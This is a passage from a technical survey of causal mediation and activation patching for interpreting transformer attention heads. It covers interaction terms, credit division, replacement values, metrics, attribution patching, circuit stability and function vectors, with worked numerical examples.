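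$$g(s,t) = \Phi(z^* + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B).$$

The four outcomes are the values of $g$ when $s$ and $t$ are each 0 or 1. Restoring moves $s$ from 0 to 1 with $t = 0$, and corrupting compares the same two values of $s$ with $t = 1$. The interaction is the difference between these two changes:

$$
\begin{aligned}
INT &= [g(1,1) - g(0,1)] - [g(1,0) - g(0,0)] \\
&= \int_0^1 \left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial s}(s,1) - \frac{\partial g}{\partial s}(s,0)\right] ds \\
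&= \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial t\,\partial s}(s,t)\; dt\, ds
= \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B .
\end{aligned}
$$

The second and third lines each express a difference as the integral of a slope. $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Phi$, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. It measures how much the slope of $\Phi$ in one direction changes as $z$ moves in another.

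If $\Phi$ is affine between the four runs, meaning a constant plus a linear function, all second derivatives are zero and so is the interaction. The interaction is also zero if the head's output, or everything else in the stream, is the same for both inputs. Otherwise it has a ceiling:

$$|INT| \le \|\delta_M\|\;\|\delta_B\|\; \max \|\nabla^2 \Phi\|,$$

where the last factor is the strongest curvature anywhere in the parallelogram.

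Suppose the stream has only two entries, both 1 in the reference run, and $\Phi$ multiplies them. The head adds 2 to the first entry, and everything else adds 3 to the second. The outcome is 1 with neither change, 3 with only the head's change, 4 with only the other change, and 12 with both. The NIE is therefore 2, the TIE is 8, and the interaction is 6, which equals the ceiling of 2 × 3 × 1. If both changes are half as large, the NIE also halves, to 1, but the interaction falls to a quarter, 1.5. Smaller changes therefore bring the NIE and TIE closer together, even relative to their size.

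To test this, Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched outputs of six heads from their clean values to their corrupted values. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as the formula predicts when $\delta_B$ stays fixed and the curvature is fairly constant.

They also ranked all heads by each measure and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists, where 1 means identical rankings. In GPT-2 small the results were:

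| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, with the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than (completing a range of years) | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, with three new names | 0.509 |

In larger models, the correlation fell to 0.15 for the indirect-object task with new names (GPT-2 medium) and 0.10 for Greater-Than (GPT-2 XL).

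The paper attributes these differences mainly to how similar the two prompts are. That fits the two versions of the indirect-object task, but it can't be the whole explanation if similarity means the number of words that differ. Greater-Than prompts look like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and in the pairs described in the paper's appendix, the only edit is changing the last two digits of the first year to 01, which is as small as making a noun plural. The differences depend on how far the edit moves the internal vectors and how curved the network's function is between the original and edited vectors.

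Some benchmarks for circuit-finding methods involve almost no interaction. They use transformers compiled from known programs, which store each variable in its own part of the residual stream. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no interaction above 0.00001 for any mediator. Good results on these models therefore don't show that a method can handle interaction in a trained one.

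### Does this contradict the additivity found in 2020?

The gender-bias correlation of 0.603 seems to conflict with the result of Vig and colleagues, whose fitted line showed that a head's two mediated effects are nearly equal on average.

The two results may concern different prompts. The 2020 figures come from the pronoun sentences, not the profession prompts, which have far larger total effects. Vaidvanathan and colleagues don't say which kind of prompt gave their figure of 0.603. They attribute the earlier additivity to the small pronoun edit, but that explanation is weaker if their own figure comes from the same sentences.

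The studies also differ in their mediators, since Vig and colleagues swapped only a head's attention weights, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues swapped its whole output, which includes whatever the head takes from the edited word itself. Vig and colleagues' 2020 study measured the outcome as a ratio of probabilities, and the interaction between heads depends on the scale of measurement.

Even on identical data, though, both numbers could be right, because the statistics measure different things. Heads with large effects dominate a fitted line, whereas a rank correlation counts every head equally. Suppose ten of the 144 heads have effects from 1 to 10 that are the same under both measures, while the other 134 have tiny effects that each measure ranks at random. A line would fit almost perfectly, but the rank correlation would be only about 0.19. A low rank correlation is therefore worrying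 only if the heads with the largest effects change rank, as they do in the indirect-object task. Checking this for gender bias would require comparing the top heads under both mediators and on both sets of prompts.

### Patching several heads at once

Corrupting all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68, but corrupting only the 26 heads in the circuit lowers it by 4.75. The circuit's owed share, which is the second drop divided by the first, is therefore 129%. Corrupting only the circuit caused the larger drop on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual sentences do not explain the result.

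For two sets of heads $A$ and $B$, write $L(A)$ for the loss when one corrupts $A$. The cross-interaction is what remains when the separate losses don't add up to the joint one:

$$L(A \cup B) = L(A) + L(B) + \text{xINT}(A, B).$$

Corrupting the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact. Corrupting only the circuit lowers it by 4.75, and corrupting all the heads lowers it by 3.68, so the cross-interaction is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44 ≈ −2.5. The interaction is negative because the heads outside the circuit push the model towards the wrong name once the circuit is corrupted, and corrupting them as well improves the logit difference by 1.08.

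A positive cross-interaction means that each set of heads matters more when the other is corrupted, as with two heads that can each supply the answer. A negative one means that each set matters less, which happens when the answer needs both heads or when one head only passes on what the other sends. In that simple chain, corrupting either head removes the whole effect, so corrupting both can't remove more.

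Each S-inhibition head has a negative cross-interaction with every duplicate token, induction and previous token head (36 pairs in total), as expected from the order in which these heads work. The strongest is −0.50, between L8H6 and L5H5.

The backup heads differ in how much their effects depend on the name movers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues corrupted the three name movers together and then measured each backup's effect again. The loss from corrupting L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from harming the prediction by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But the effects of three of the four backups that most resemble name movers changed by at most 0.02.

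The fourth, L10H6, responded moderately, with its loss rising from 0.18 to 0.27. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found the same tendency in this head's direct contribution to the logit difference, which grew from 0.07 to 0.21 after the name movers were removed. L10H6 gives the right name an attention weight of 0.29 even in the intact model, so its attention pattern gives some indication of its role while its effect is still small.

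The negative name mover L10H7 lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact network but raises it by 0.27 once the name movers are corrupted. This change of 1.52 is larger than the changes for all eight backup heads combined, which add up to about 1.06. These figures are not shares of a common total, but they suggest that much of the repair in this circuit comes from heads that stop lowering the logit difference, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues.

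Feed-forward layers can overlap in the same way. In the Greater-Than task, ablating the second feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small lowers performance by 0.374, and ablating the third lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate effects.

Three heads require a cross-interaction term for each pair and another for the trio, which captures whatever the pairs leave unexplained. The circuit's 26 heads require about 67 million terms, one for every subset of two or more heads. Nobody can interpret that many numbers, so researchers have looked for ways to assign each head a single number.

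### Dividing the credit

The most direct way to divide a joint effect among heads is to start from the reference run, switch the heads to their new values one at a time, and credit each head with the change it causes. The credits always add up to the joint effect, but they depend on the order of switching. If two heads form an OR, so that switching either one alone produces the full effect, the head switched first gets all the credit.

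Statisticians who study mediation in people have counted the ways to split a total effect. One mediator allows only the two exact splits described earlier. With two mediators, where the first may influence the second, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* finds 24 ways to divide the total among the four possible paths. For $n$ mediators there are $(2^n)!$ ways, or 40,320 for three.

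Game theory offers a rule that avoids choosing, the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its members. It averages a head's credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \Big[ v(\text{heads before } i,\ \text{and } i) - v(\text{heads before } i) \Big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the change in the outcome when the heads in $S$ take their new values. Suppose head A alone produces 2 units, head B alone produces 1, and both together produce 6. A gets 2 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its value is 3.5, and B's is 2.5. The rule has split the extra 3 units equally.

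If we treat a head and the rest of the run as two players, the head's Shapley value is the average of its NIE and TIE. For L9H9 this is 1.43, or 39% of the total effect. The average hides the fact that the head can produce 70% of the effect alone, while removing it reduces the effect by 8%.

The equal split follows from a few conditions, chiefly that the credits add up to the total, that interchangeable heads get equal credit, and that a head which never changes anything gets none. These rules are reasonable for dividing money, but the resulting credits don't show how a mechanism is structured. Two heads get half each whether they form an AND or an OR. Two links in a chain also get half each, even though the whole effect passes through both, because the shares have to add up to 100%.

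The Shapley value also requires a lot of computation. Calculating it exactly for 26 heads takes about 67 million patched runs for each pair of prompts. Averaging over 1,000 random orders of the heads gives an estimate with about 26,000 runs.

In 2017, Vansteelandt and Daniel proposed another approach for studies of people, called interventional effects. Instead of giving each person the mediator value they would have had in the other condition, one draws a value at random from everyone's values in that condition. The effect through one mediator is the average change in the outcome when its distribution shifts while the distributions of the others stay fixed. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, write the resulting decomposition, following later work by Loh and colleagues, as

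$$TE = DE + \sum_j IE_j + IE_\mu,$$

where $DE$ is the direct effect, $IE_j$ is the effect through mediator $j$, and $IE_\mu$ is a remainder for the dependence among the mediators. The method doesn't require researchers to know which mediator influences which. It still requires them to have measured all the relevant common causes.

The remainder can account for the whole effect. For example, two heads might each output 0 on half of the prompts and 1 on the other half, with an outcome of 1 when they agree and 0 when they don't. Under the reference input the heads are independent, so they agree half of the time and the average outcome is 0.5. Under the changed input they always agree, so the average outcome rises to 1. Neither head's own distribution has changed, so both individual effects are zero.

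The main attraction of these effects is that researchers can estimate them without the untestable cross-world assumption, but in a network, patching already makes that assumption unnecessary. Random draws would also discard the match between a head's output and the sentence that produced it. These effects could still be useful for a question about a whole set of prompts, such as what would happen if a head's output varied as usual but no longer depended on the particular sentence.

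### Remove the interaction or report it?

Interaction makes it hard to explain a network one part at a time, and one response is to build networks that have less of it. Rountree and colleagues do this for networks that fly simulated aircraft, drive a simulated car or classify birds. They add a module on top of a trained network and give it one vector for each human concept, such as "climb" or "has yellow belly". While training the module, they penalise any difference between the effect of all the concepts together and the sum of their separate effects. This gives each concept's share of the effect a clearer meaning. But the original network stays frozen, so the method doesn't reduce the interactions inside it, and we can't use it to find out what an existing language model's heads contribute.

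Researchers can also reduce interaction by choosing closer prompts, but the comparison may then test less of the mechanism. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues swapped the two names instead of introducing three new ones, the two rankings nearly agreed. But all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26, including L5H5, which had ranked second when heads were ranked by corrupting. This is probably because the repeated name stays in the same position after the swap, and these heads mostly signal position.

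Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend treating the interaction as a finding, as Ikram and VanderWeele did in medicine. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, the interaction is negative for the name movers and most of the backups, which other components can partly replace, and positive for the heads that matter only in the right context.

This is the better policy for existing models, because the interaction is part of what the network computes. But a head's INT alone doesn't reveal its role. The negative name movers and the induction heads both have a positive INT, for different reasons, and only tests of pairs distinguished them. Group knockouts had also already identified the groups in this circuit. In an unfamiliar model, a large INT is mainly a reason to test that head together with others. Testing every pair of GPT-2 small's heads takes 10,296 patched runs for each pair of prompts,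 but only 325 if single-head tests have narrowed the candidates to 26 heads.

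## How much do prompts, replacement values and metrics change the answer?

Patching measures a head's role in the difference between two prompts, so the edit that separates them determines which information the test can trace. Zhang and Nanda compared two edits to indirect-object sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". They first replaced only the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They counted a head as detected if the effect of restoring it was more than two standard deviations from the average across heads. Over 500 prompts, this edit detected at most one of the three name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When they instead changed the first "John" and "Mary" and kept the second "John", almost every variant of the method detected all three. They suggest that the first edit traces which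 name the sentence repeats, while the second shows where the model processes the names themselves.

If several words matter to a task, it is therefore worth editing each of them in turn.

### Which replacement values define a natural effect?

A natural effect requires the value that the head takes on a particular reference input. Some common replacements don't meet this condition:

| Replacement | Value given to the head | Natural effect? |
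|---|---|---|
| Token swap | Its output on the same sentence with one or more words changed | Yes |
| Unrelated prompt | Its output on a different text | Yes, but for a contrast in which nearly everything differs |
| Gaussian noise | Its output after random numbers are added to the embeddings of key words | Formally yes, but no text has these embeddings |
| Zero | A vector of zeros | No |
| Mean | Its average output over a dataset | No |
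| Learned constant | A fixed vector trained to do as little harm as possible | No |

The last three are ablations, so they measure controlled effects. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that mean ablation gives the head an activation that no input produces, so the natural indirect effect and the mediated interaction are undefined.

Mean ablation and patching from other prompts can give very different results. Suppose a head outputs 1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the other half, and a later component squares this number. Patching from any prompt leaves the square at 1, but mean ablation replaces the output with its average, 0, so the square becomes 0. If the rest of the network were linear, a single mean-ablated run would give the same result as averaging many patched runs.

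Constants also differ in what they remove. A mean over similar sentences keeps whatever those sentences have in common, such as the information that a name comes next, while zero removes that too. A learned constant is trained to be as harmless as possible, so any remaining loss comes from the missing information about the particular prompt rather than from a badly chosen constant.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows how the choice of replacement value can change which circuit counts as correct. Its example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input, so patching leaves the connection's value unchanged but zeroing destroys it. An earlier benchmark had included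 this connection in the correct circuit, and three automatic search methods based on patching seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used patching to define the correct circuit as well, and ran all three searches on single connections, every method found the circuit perfectly.

### Noise or a word swap?

Zhang and Nanda compared word swaps with Gaussian noise in GPT-2 small, applying each to the second "John". The table shows how many heads of each type they detected, out of the number they were looking for:

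| Edit and outcome | Name movers | Duplicate token | S-inhibition | Negative name movers | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, probability | 1/3 | 0/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Noise, probability | 0/3 | 1/2 | 2/4 | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| Swap, logit difference | 1/3 | 0/2 | 3/4 | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| Noise, logit difference | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/2 | 1/2 |

All the detected heads belong to the known circuit, so they are not random false positives. But with noise corruption and probability as the metric, one duplicate token head, L0H10, appeared to harm the prediction, although earlier work had found that it helps.

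Noise may disrupt the mechanism as well as remove information. On normal prompts, the name movers give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. A swap preserves this pattern with the names exchanged, but after noise the name movers split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers, recovers the full logit difference after a swap (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

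The discrepancy was larger for feed-forward layers. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps. But swaps gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps when a suitable replacement word with the same number of tokens exists, and noise otherwise.

### Probability or logit difference?

On one prompt with only two possible answers, probability and logit difference always rank heads in the same order, because one rises whenever the other does. Averaging over prompts can reverse the order. Suppose the logit difference is 6 on prompt 1, where the softmax is saturated, and 0 on prompt 2. Corrupting head A lowers it by 3 on the first prompt only, and corrupting head B lowers it by 1 on the second only:

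| | Prompt 1: logit difference | Prompt 1: probability | Prompt 2: logit difference | Prompt 2: probability | Average loss in logit difference | Average loss in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.500 | – | – |
| Head A corrupted | 3 | 0.953 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.5 | 0.022 |
| Head B corrupted | 6 | 0.998 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.116 |

Head A's effect is three times as large as head B's when measured by logit difference, but head B's is five times as large as head A's when measured by probability. The rankings differ because the slope of the probability $p$ with respect to the logit difference is $p(1-p)$, which is about 100 times smaller at a logit difference of 6 than at 0. Both rankings are correct: head B changes how often the model gives the right answer, while head A mostly changes how confident the model is in an answer it would give anyway.

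Probability can also hide harmful heads because it cannot fall below zero. After the name swap in Zhang and Nanda's experiment, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03. A head was detected as harmful only if it lowered the probability by more than 0.027, so the negative name mover L11H10, which lowered it by 0.022, went undetected. With three unrelated names, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005 and neither negative name mover was detected, though measuring the logit difference still revealed both.

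### Scores for whole circuits

The usual test of a circuit, ablating everything outside it, can also be run in many ways. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of settings. They then varied the settings for the indirect-object circuit, which had scored 87% when Wang and colleagues used average outputs as replacement values.

Ablating individual connections instead of whole outputs gave substantially higher scores. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with connections at specific word positions, had a median score well above 100%. Patching from three-name sentences instead of using averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every position. Calculating the averages from more sentences raised it.

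Vaidvanathan and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Corrupting the heads outside the circuit at every position removed 1.44 of the total effect of 3.68, so by that measure the circuit preserves only 61% of the effect, though their prompts also differed from the original ones.

The average also hides large differences between prompts. In Miller and colleagues' tests, a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero. Averaging the percentages therefore gave a much higher result than dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's. A circuit can match the model well on average even if its logit difference is too large on some prompts and too small on others.

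These results don't show that the indirect-object circuit is wrong, since some of the settings are suited to different questions. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit is meant to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if that decision is taken for granted. Scores from papers with different settings are not comparable, and a score close to 100% under one setting is weak evidence that the circuit is complete.

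### Can patching create impossible states?

Patching can put a network in a state that no text would produce. The best-known example involves patching only one direction within a component's vector. Researchers often find such directions with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a small network. For an input $x$, the hidden vector is $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is twice the second entry plus the third, so the output equals $x$. The first entry has no effect on the output, and the second is zero for every input. Suppose we run the network on 1 and replace the hidden vector's component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ with the component from a run on 3. The hidden vector changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(2, 1, 1)$,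 and the output becomes $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$. The patch produces exactly the output for an input of 3, although the third entry, which normally carries the signal, has not changed.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small by patching a feed-forward layer between indirect-object sentences with the names in opposite orders. Patching the whole layer increased the logit difference by 8%, slightly favoring the original answer, while patching a single trained direction reduced it by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix ignores, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the ignored part by itself had no effect. In the same test, a trained direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, reducing the logit difference by 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after.

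Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The toy network gives the first objection some support, because rotating its hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that such a rotation would have to mix different components in a real transformer. The comparison with the whole layer is stronger evidence than the toy network, because the trained direction had an effect that the layer as a whole did not.

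Whole-head patching can't create this illusion, because it replaces the head's entire output with one that the head produced. But it can break the cancellation between two heads' outputs. If one head always adds $x$ to the residual stream and another always adds $-x$, their sum is zero on every input. Replacing only the first head's output with $x'$ gives $x' - x$, a signal that later components would never receive without patching.

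*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric argument for why such states are common. Suppose two coordinates of a vector always lie within a circle of radius 1. If one input gives $(1, 0)$ and another gives $(0, 1)$, taking the first coordinate from the former and the second from the latter gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the circle. Only a box aligned with the coordinate axes avoids this problem for every pair of inputs. The same reasoning applies if one coordinate stands for a head's output and the other for the rest of the residual stream.

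Moving activations outside their normal range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but otherwise it can activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues construct a network that distinguishes class A from class B, then add the average difference between the classes to an example of B. The network outputs A, as intended, but only because of a unit that is inactive on every real example of A. In a slightly extended network, the same edit produces A in some contexts and a third output, C, in others.

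Their proposed remedy is to train a direction with a penalty on the distance between each patched vector and the average of real vectors that have the intended properties. In a synthetic task, this reduced the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while patch accuracy stayed above 99%. It also made the directions work better on classes they had not been trained on. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched vectors closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. But the method doesn't distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones, and a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway.

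The remedy doesn't apply to whole-head patching because the two prompts fully determine the replacement, which leaves nothing to train. Grant and colleagues didn't test head swaps, so their experiments don't show how often these go wrong. Measuring how far the patched vectors are from natural ones and repeating the patch in different contexts are two of their recommendations that are still useful here.

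### Estimating many effects from one gradient

Patching every head of GPT-2 small one at a time takes little compute, but larger models and finer units require much more. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron values on a 1,024-token prompt, each of which would need a separate patching run.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate based on the gradient, which gives the slope of the outcome with respect to every internal value:

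$$Y(x, M(x^*)) - Y(x) \;\approx\; \big(M(x^*) - M(x)\big)\cdot \left.\frac{\partial Y}{\partial M}\right|_{\text{run on } x}.$$

Two forward passes give the values of $M$, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. The left side is the total indirect effect with its sign reversed. To estimate Pearl's natural indirect effect instead, a researcher would multiply the gradient from the run on $x^*$ by $M(x) - M(x^*)$.

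The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays roughly constant between the two values, and for saturated attention it doesn't. For a head that splits its attention between two tokens, the first token's weight is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Suppose the difference is 10 in the current run and patching a query changes it to −2. The weight falls from 0.99995 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the slope at 10 is only 0.000045, so the estimated change is −12 × 0.000045 ≈ −0.0005. Attribution patching would therefore miss a query that redirects most of the head's attention.

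The improved method, AtP\*, calculates this step exactly. It combines the patched query with the current keys to get the new attention weights $a_{\text{patched}}$, and uses the gradient only from there on:

$$\text{estimate} = \big(a_{\text{patched}} - a\big)\cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}.$$

It treats keys similarly, and the whole correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The correction covers only the softmax that directly follows the patched query or key. When a head acts by changing a later head's attention, as the S-inhibition heads do, the estimate for the earlier head's output still uses the gradient through the later head's softmax.

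AtP\* also corrects errors that arise when effects along different paths nearly cancel. Suppose a component adds 5 units to the outcome directly and removes 4.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the amount removed by 10%, the estimate is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true effect. AtP\* therefore recalculates the estimate once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values. This requires one backward pass per layer.

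In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching located the most important components with less compute than the other approximations they tried, and that AtP\* missed fewer of them. They use the estimates to choose which components to patch directly. Direct patching shows which of the chosen components were overestimated, but it can't detect components that were left out because their estimates were too low. To check for those, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate an upper limit on the size of any effect they might have missed.

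### How stable are the results?

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much patching scores vary between prompts. For connections in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often about half the mean for exact scores, and often exceeded the mean for scores estimated with gradients.

An average can still be reliable despite this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the standard error with 100 independent prompts is only 5% of the mean. Turning the scores into a list of important components is a larger problem, because small changes in the scores can move many components across the cutoff.

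Méloux and colleagues tested this by bootstrapping. For each model and task, they drew 100 samples from the original prompts, with repetition, each the same size as the original set. They then used a gradient-based method to find a circuit for each sample. The average overlap between two circuits (shared connections divided by all connections that appear in either) was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their connections. Newly generated datasets gave an overlap of 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. Resampling gave the lowest overlap, which is odd because new datasets of the same size should vary at least as much. Differences between the datasets may therefore explain part of the gap.

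The search settings also affected which circuit was found. On the task of completing a range of years, searches with two different settings found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with only three connections in common. Yet the circuits' answers differed from the full model's about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts. This is good evidence that such a search need not lead to a unique circuit. The low overlaps on the indirect-object task are weaker evidence, because those circuits' answers differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts, so the search had not found a working circuit.

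*Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes guarantees that a discovered circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the dataset. For methods without such guarantees, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much the discovered circuits overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

### Reporting uncertainty

A study of individual heads should give an interval for each average effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues, for example, report a total effect of 3.68 ± 0.15 over 1,000 pairs of prompts. This implies a standard deviation between pairs of about 2.4, so 50 pairs would have given an interval of about ± 0.67. The interval describes only the uncertainty of the average, and the effect on a single pair can easily be several units away from that average.

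Prompts built from the same template are not fully independent, so a thousand sentences from 15 templates contain less information than a thousand unrelated sentences. A bootstrap that resamples whole templates accounts for this. For a mediated fraction, both the indirect and the total effect should be recalculated in each bootstrap sample, because their errors are often correlated.

Choosing the strongest of many heads biases their estimated effects upward. Suppose none of 144 heads has any effect, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 144 results will be about 0.13 on average, and an ordinary 95% interval around it would exclude zero. About seven heads would also pass Zhang and Nanda's test of being two standard deviations from the mean. A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted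 error rate by the number of tests. For 144 heads and an overall error rate of 5%, an effect would have to be about 3.6 standard errors from zero, instead of the usual 2.

This correction reduces false discoveries, but the measured effects of the selected heads still tend to be too high. To avoid this, a researcher can select heads on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another. The second set should use different templates if the claim is meant to cover more than the original templates.

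None of these intervals accounts for the choice of edit, replacement value or outcome. A study should therefore repeat its main analysis with at least one reasonable alternative for each and report all the results, including any that change which heads rank highest.

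## Do the heads found this way explain and control behaviour?

Mediation scores are measured by intervening on the model, so a head with a high score does affect the outcome on the prompts tested. The score is more useful if it also predicts results that haven't been measured, such as which new problems the model will fail without the head, or whether the head's output can produce the behaviour in a different prompt. Studies since 2023 have tested such predictions with mixed results. Removing high-scoring heads usually does more damage than removing others, but similar scores have been a poor guide to where to edit a model.

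### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, studied tasks that a model picks up from examples in its prompt. After "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", for instance, a model may write "slow". They looked for the heads that carry the task itself, here "give the opposite", to the end of the prompt. The method has four steps:

1. Run many prompts for one task and average each head's output at the last token. Call this average $\bar o_h$.
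2. Make uninformative prompts by shuffling the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show the task.
3. Run each uninformative prompt $q$ with and without the head's output replaced by $\bar o_h$. The head's score is the average rise in the probability of the right answer $y$.
4. Add up the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads, and add this sum, the function vector, to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt.

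$$\text{score}_h = E\big[\,p(y \mid q,\; o_h := \bar o_h) - p(y \mid q)\,\big], \qquad v = \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top heads}} \bar o_h .$$

The score resembles the numerator of the explained share, since both restore a head in an uninformative run. But the score uses the head's average output over prompts, instead of its output on one matched prompt, to remove whatever is specific to single prompts. For example, suppose a head's outputs on three prompts are (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), where the first entry encodes the task and the second the word. Their average is (2, 0), which keeps only the task.

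Step 4 tests a real prediction because the scores come from replacing one head at a time in its own layer, whereas the function vector combines several heads and is added at a single layer. Todd and colleagues found that adding the vector made models perform the task in prompts without examples and in ordinary text, with the strongest effects in middle layers. The vectors often encoded which answers were possible, but that information alone was not enough to reconstruct a working vector.

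How well such vectors work depends on the model and the task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a steering score of 1.00 for capitalising words in instruction-tuned Gemma-2 and 0.06 in base Mistral. For naming a country's capital, the scores are 1.00 in Gemma-2 and 0.48 in Mistral.

### Vectors for visual relations

*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to two models that process images and text. Each model receives a picture and the name of one object, and has to name another object that has a certain relation to it, such as "above". In the uninformative prompts, each of the four examples shows a different relation.

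Fu and colleagues used 4,000 synthetic images to choose ten heads per relation and build the vectors. They then trained the vectors on 1,000 further images, without changing the model's weights. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 new images of objects that appeared in neither set:

| Model | Four examples in the prompt | Function vector, no examples | Trained function vector, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
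| OpenFlamingo | 9.4% | 11% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 21.3% | 23.3% | 72.2% |

The untrained vectors did slightly better than prompts with four examples. Qwen3-VL's jump to 72.2% came from the training, so it is little evidence about whether the scores had picked the right heads. Testing that would require training vectors built from ten random heads in the same way, but the main comparisons are with prompts containing no examples or a few.

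This control matters because training an edit can make it work at many locations. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch studied heads that seemed to govern truthfulness. Once they optimised the edits, editing randomly chosen heads could be as effective as editing those heads.

Fu and colleagues also combined the vectors for "above", "below", "left of" and "right of" to handle diagonal relations such as "above left". They weighted each vector by how strongly it supported the right answer in a single example. Qwen3-VL then answered 45.1% of the new problems correctly, compared with 28.7% when the prompt contained four examples.

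### Removing the chosen heads

Schaumlöffel and colleagues looked for the heads that let a model recognise an object in a picture and draw a box around it. They ran the model on two versions of each of 50 pictures, one with the object and one with it edited out, and patched one head at a time from the first run into the second. Their "mediation fraction" is the explained share when the outcome is the perplexity of the correct answer.

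The highest-scoring heads were mostly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5 and layers 16 to 22 of InternVL-3.5. Setting these heads to zero reduced the accuracy of the boxes much more than zeroing the same number of heads with scores near zero.

This is good evidence that the ranking is informative, but the control is weak. Heads with scores near zero are mostly in other layers, so the comparison is partly between layers rather than heads. Random heads from the same layers would be a better control. Schaumlöffel and colleagues write that a handful of heads mediate "nearly the entire causal effect". Individual scores can't establish this, because the shares explained by each head need not add up to the share they explain jointly. They would have to patch those heads simultaneously.

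Haputhanthri and colleagues found their "search heads" in layer 19 of Molmo-7B by swapping attention maps one head at a time. As the model wrote object A's coordinates, they replaced a head's attention map with that head's map for object B. The head's score is how much this raised the logit for B's coordinates relative to the logit for A's. If A's logit leads by 3 before the swap and B's leads by 1 after it, the score is 4. This score is a natural indirect effect in logits, with the attention weights as the mediator, but the total effect is also needed to calculate the head's share of it.

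They tested whether such heads matter in a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, where they used 13 images to find similar heads. Preventing a few of these heads from attending to the image substantially lowered accuracy on 100 examples, while doing the same to random or low-scoring heads did not. The experiment supports the idea that such heads matter, but doesn't show what would happen to Molmo without its own search heads.

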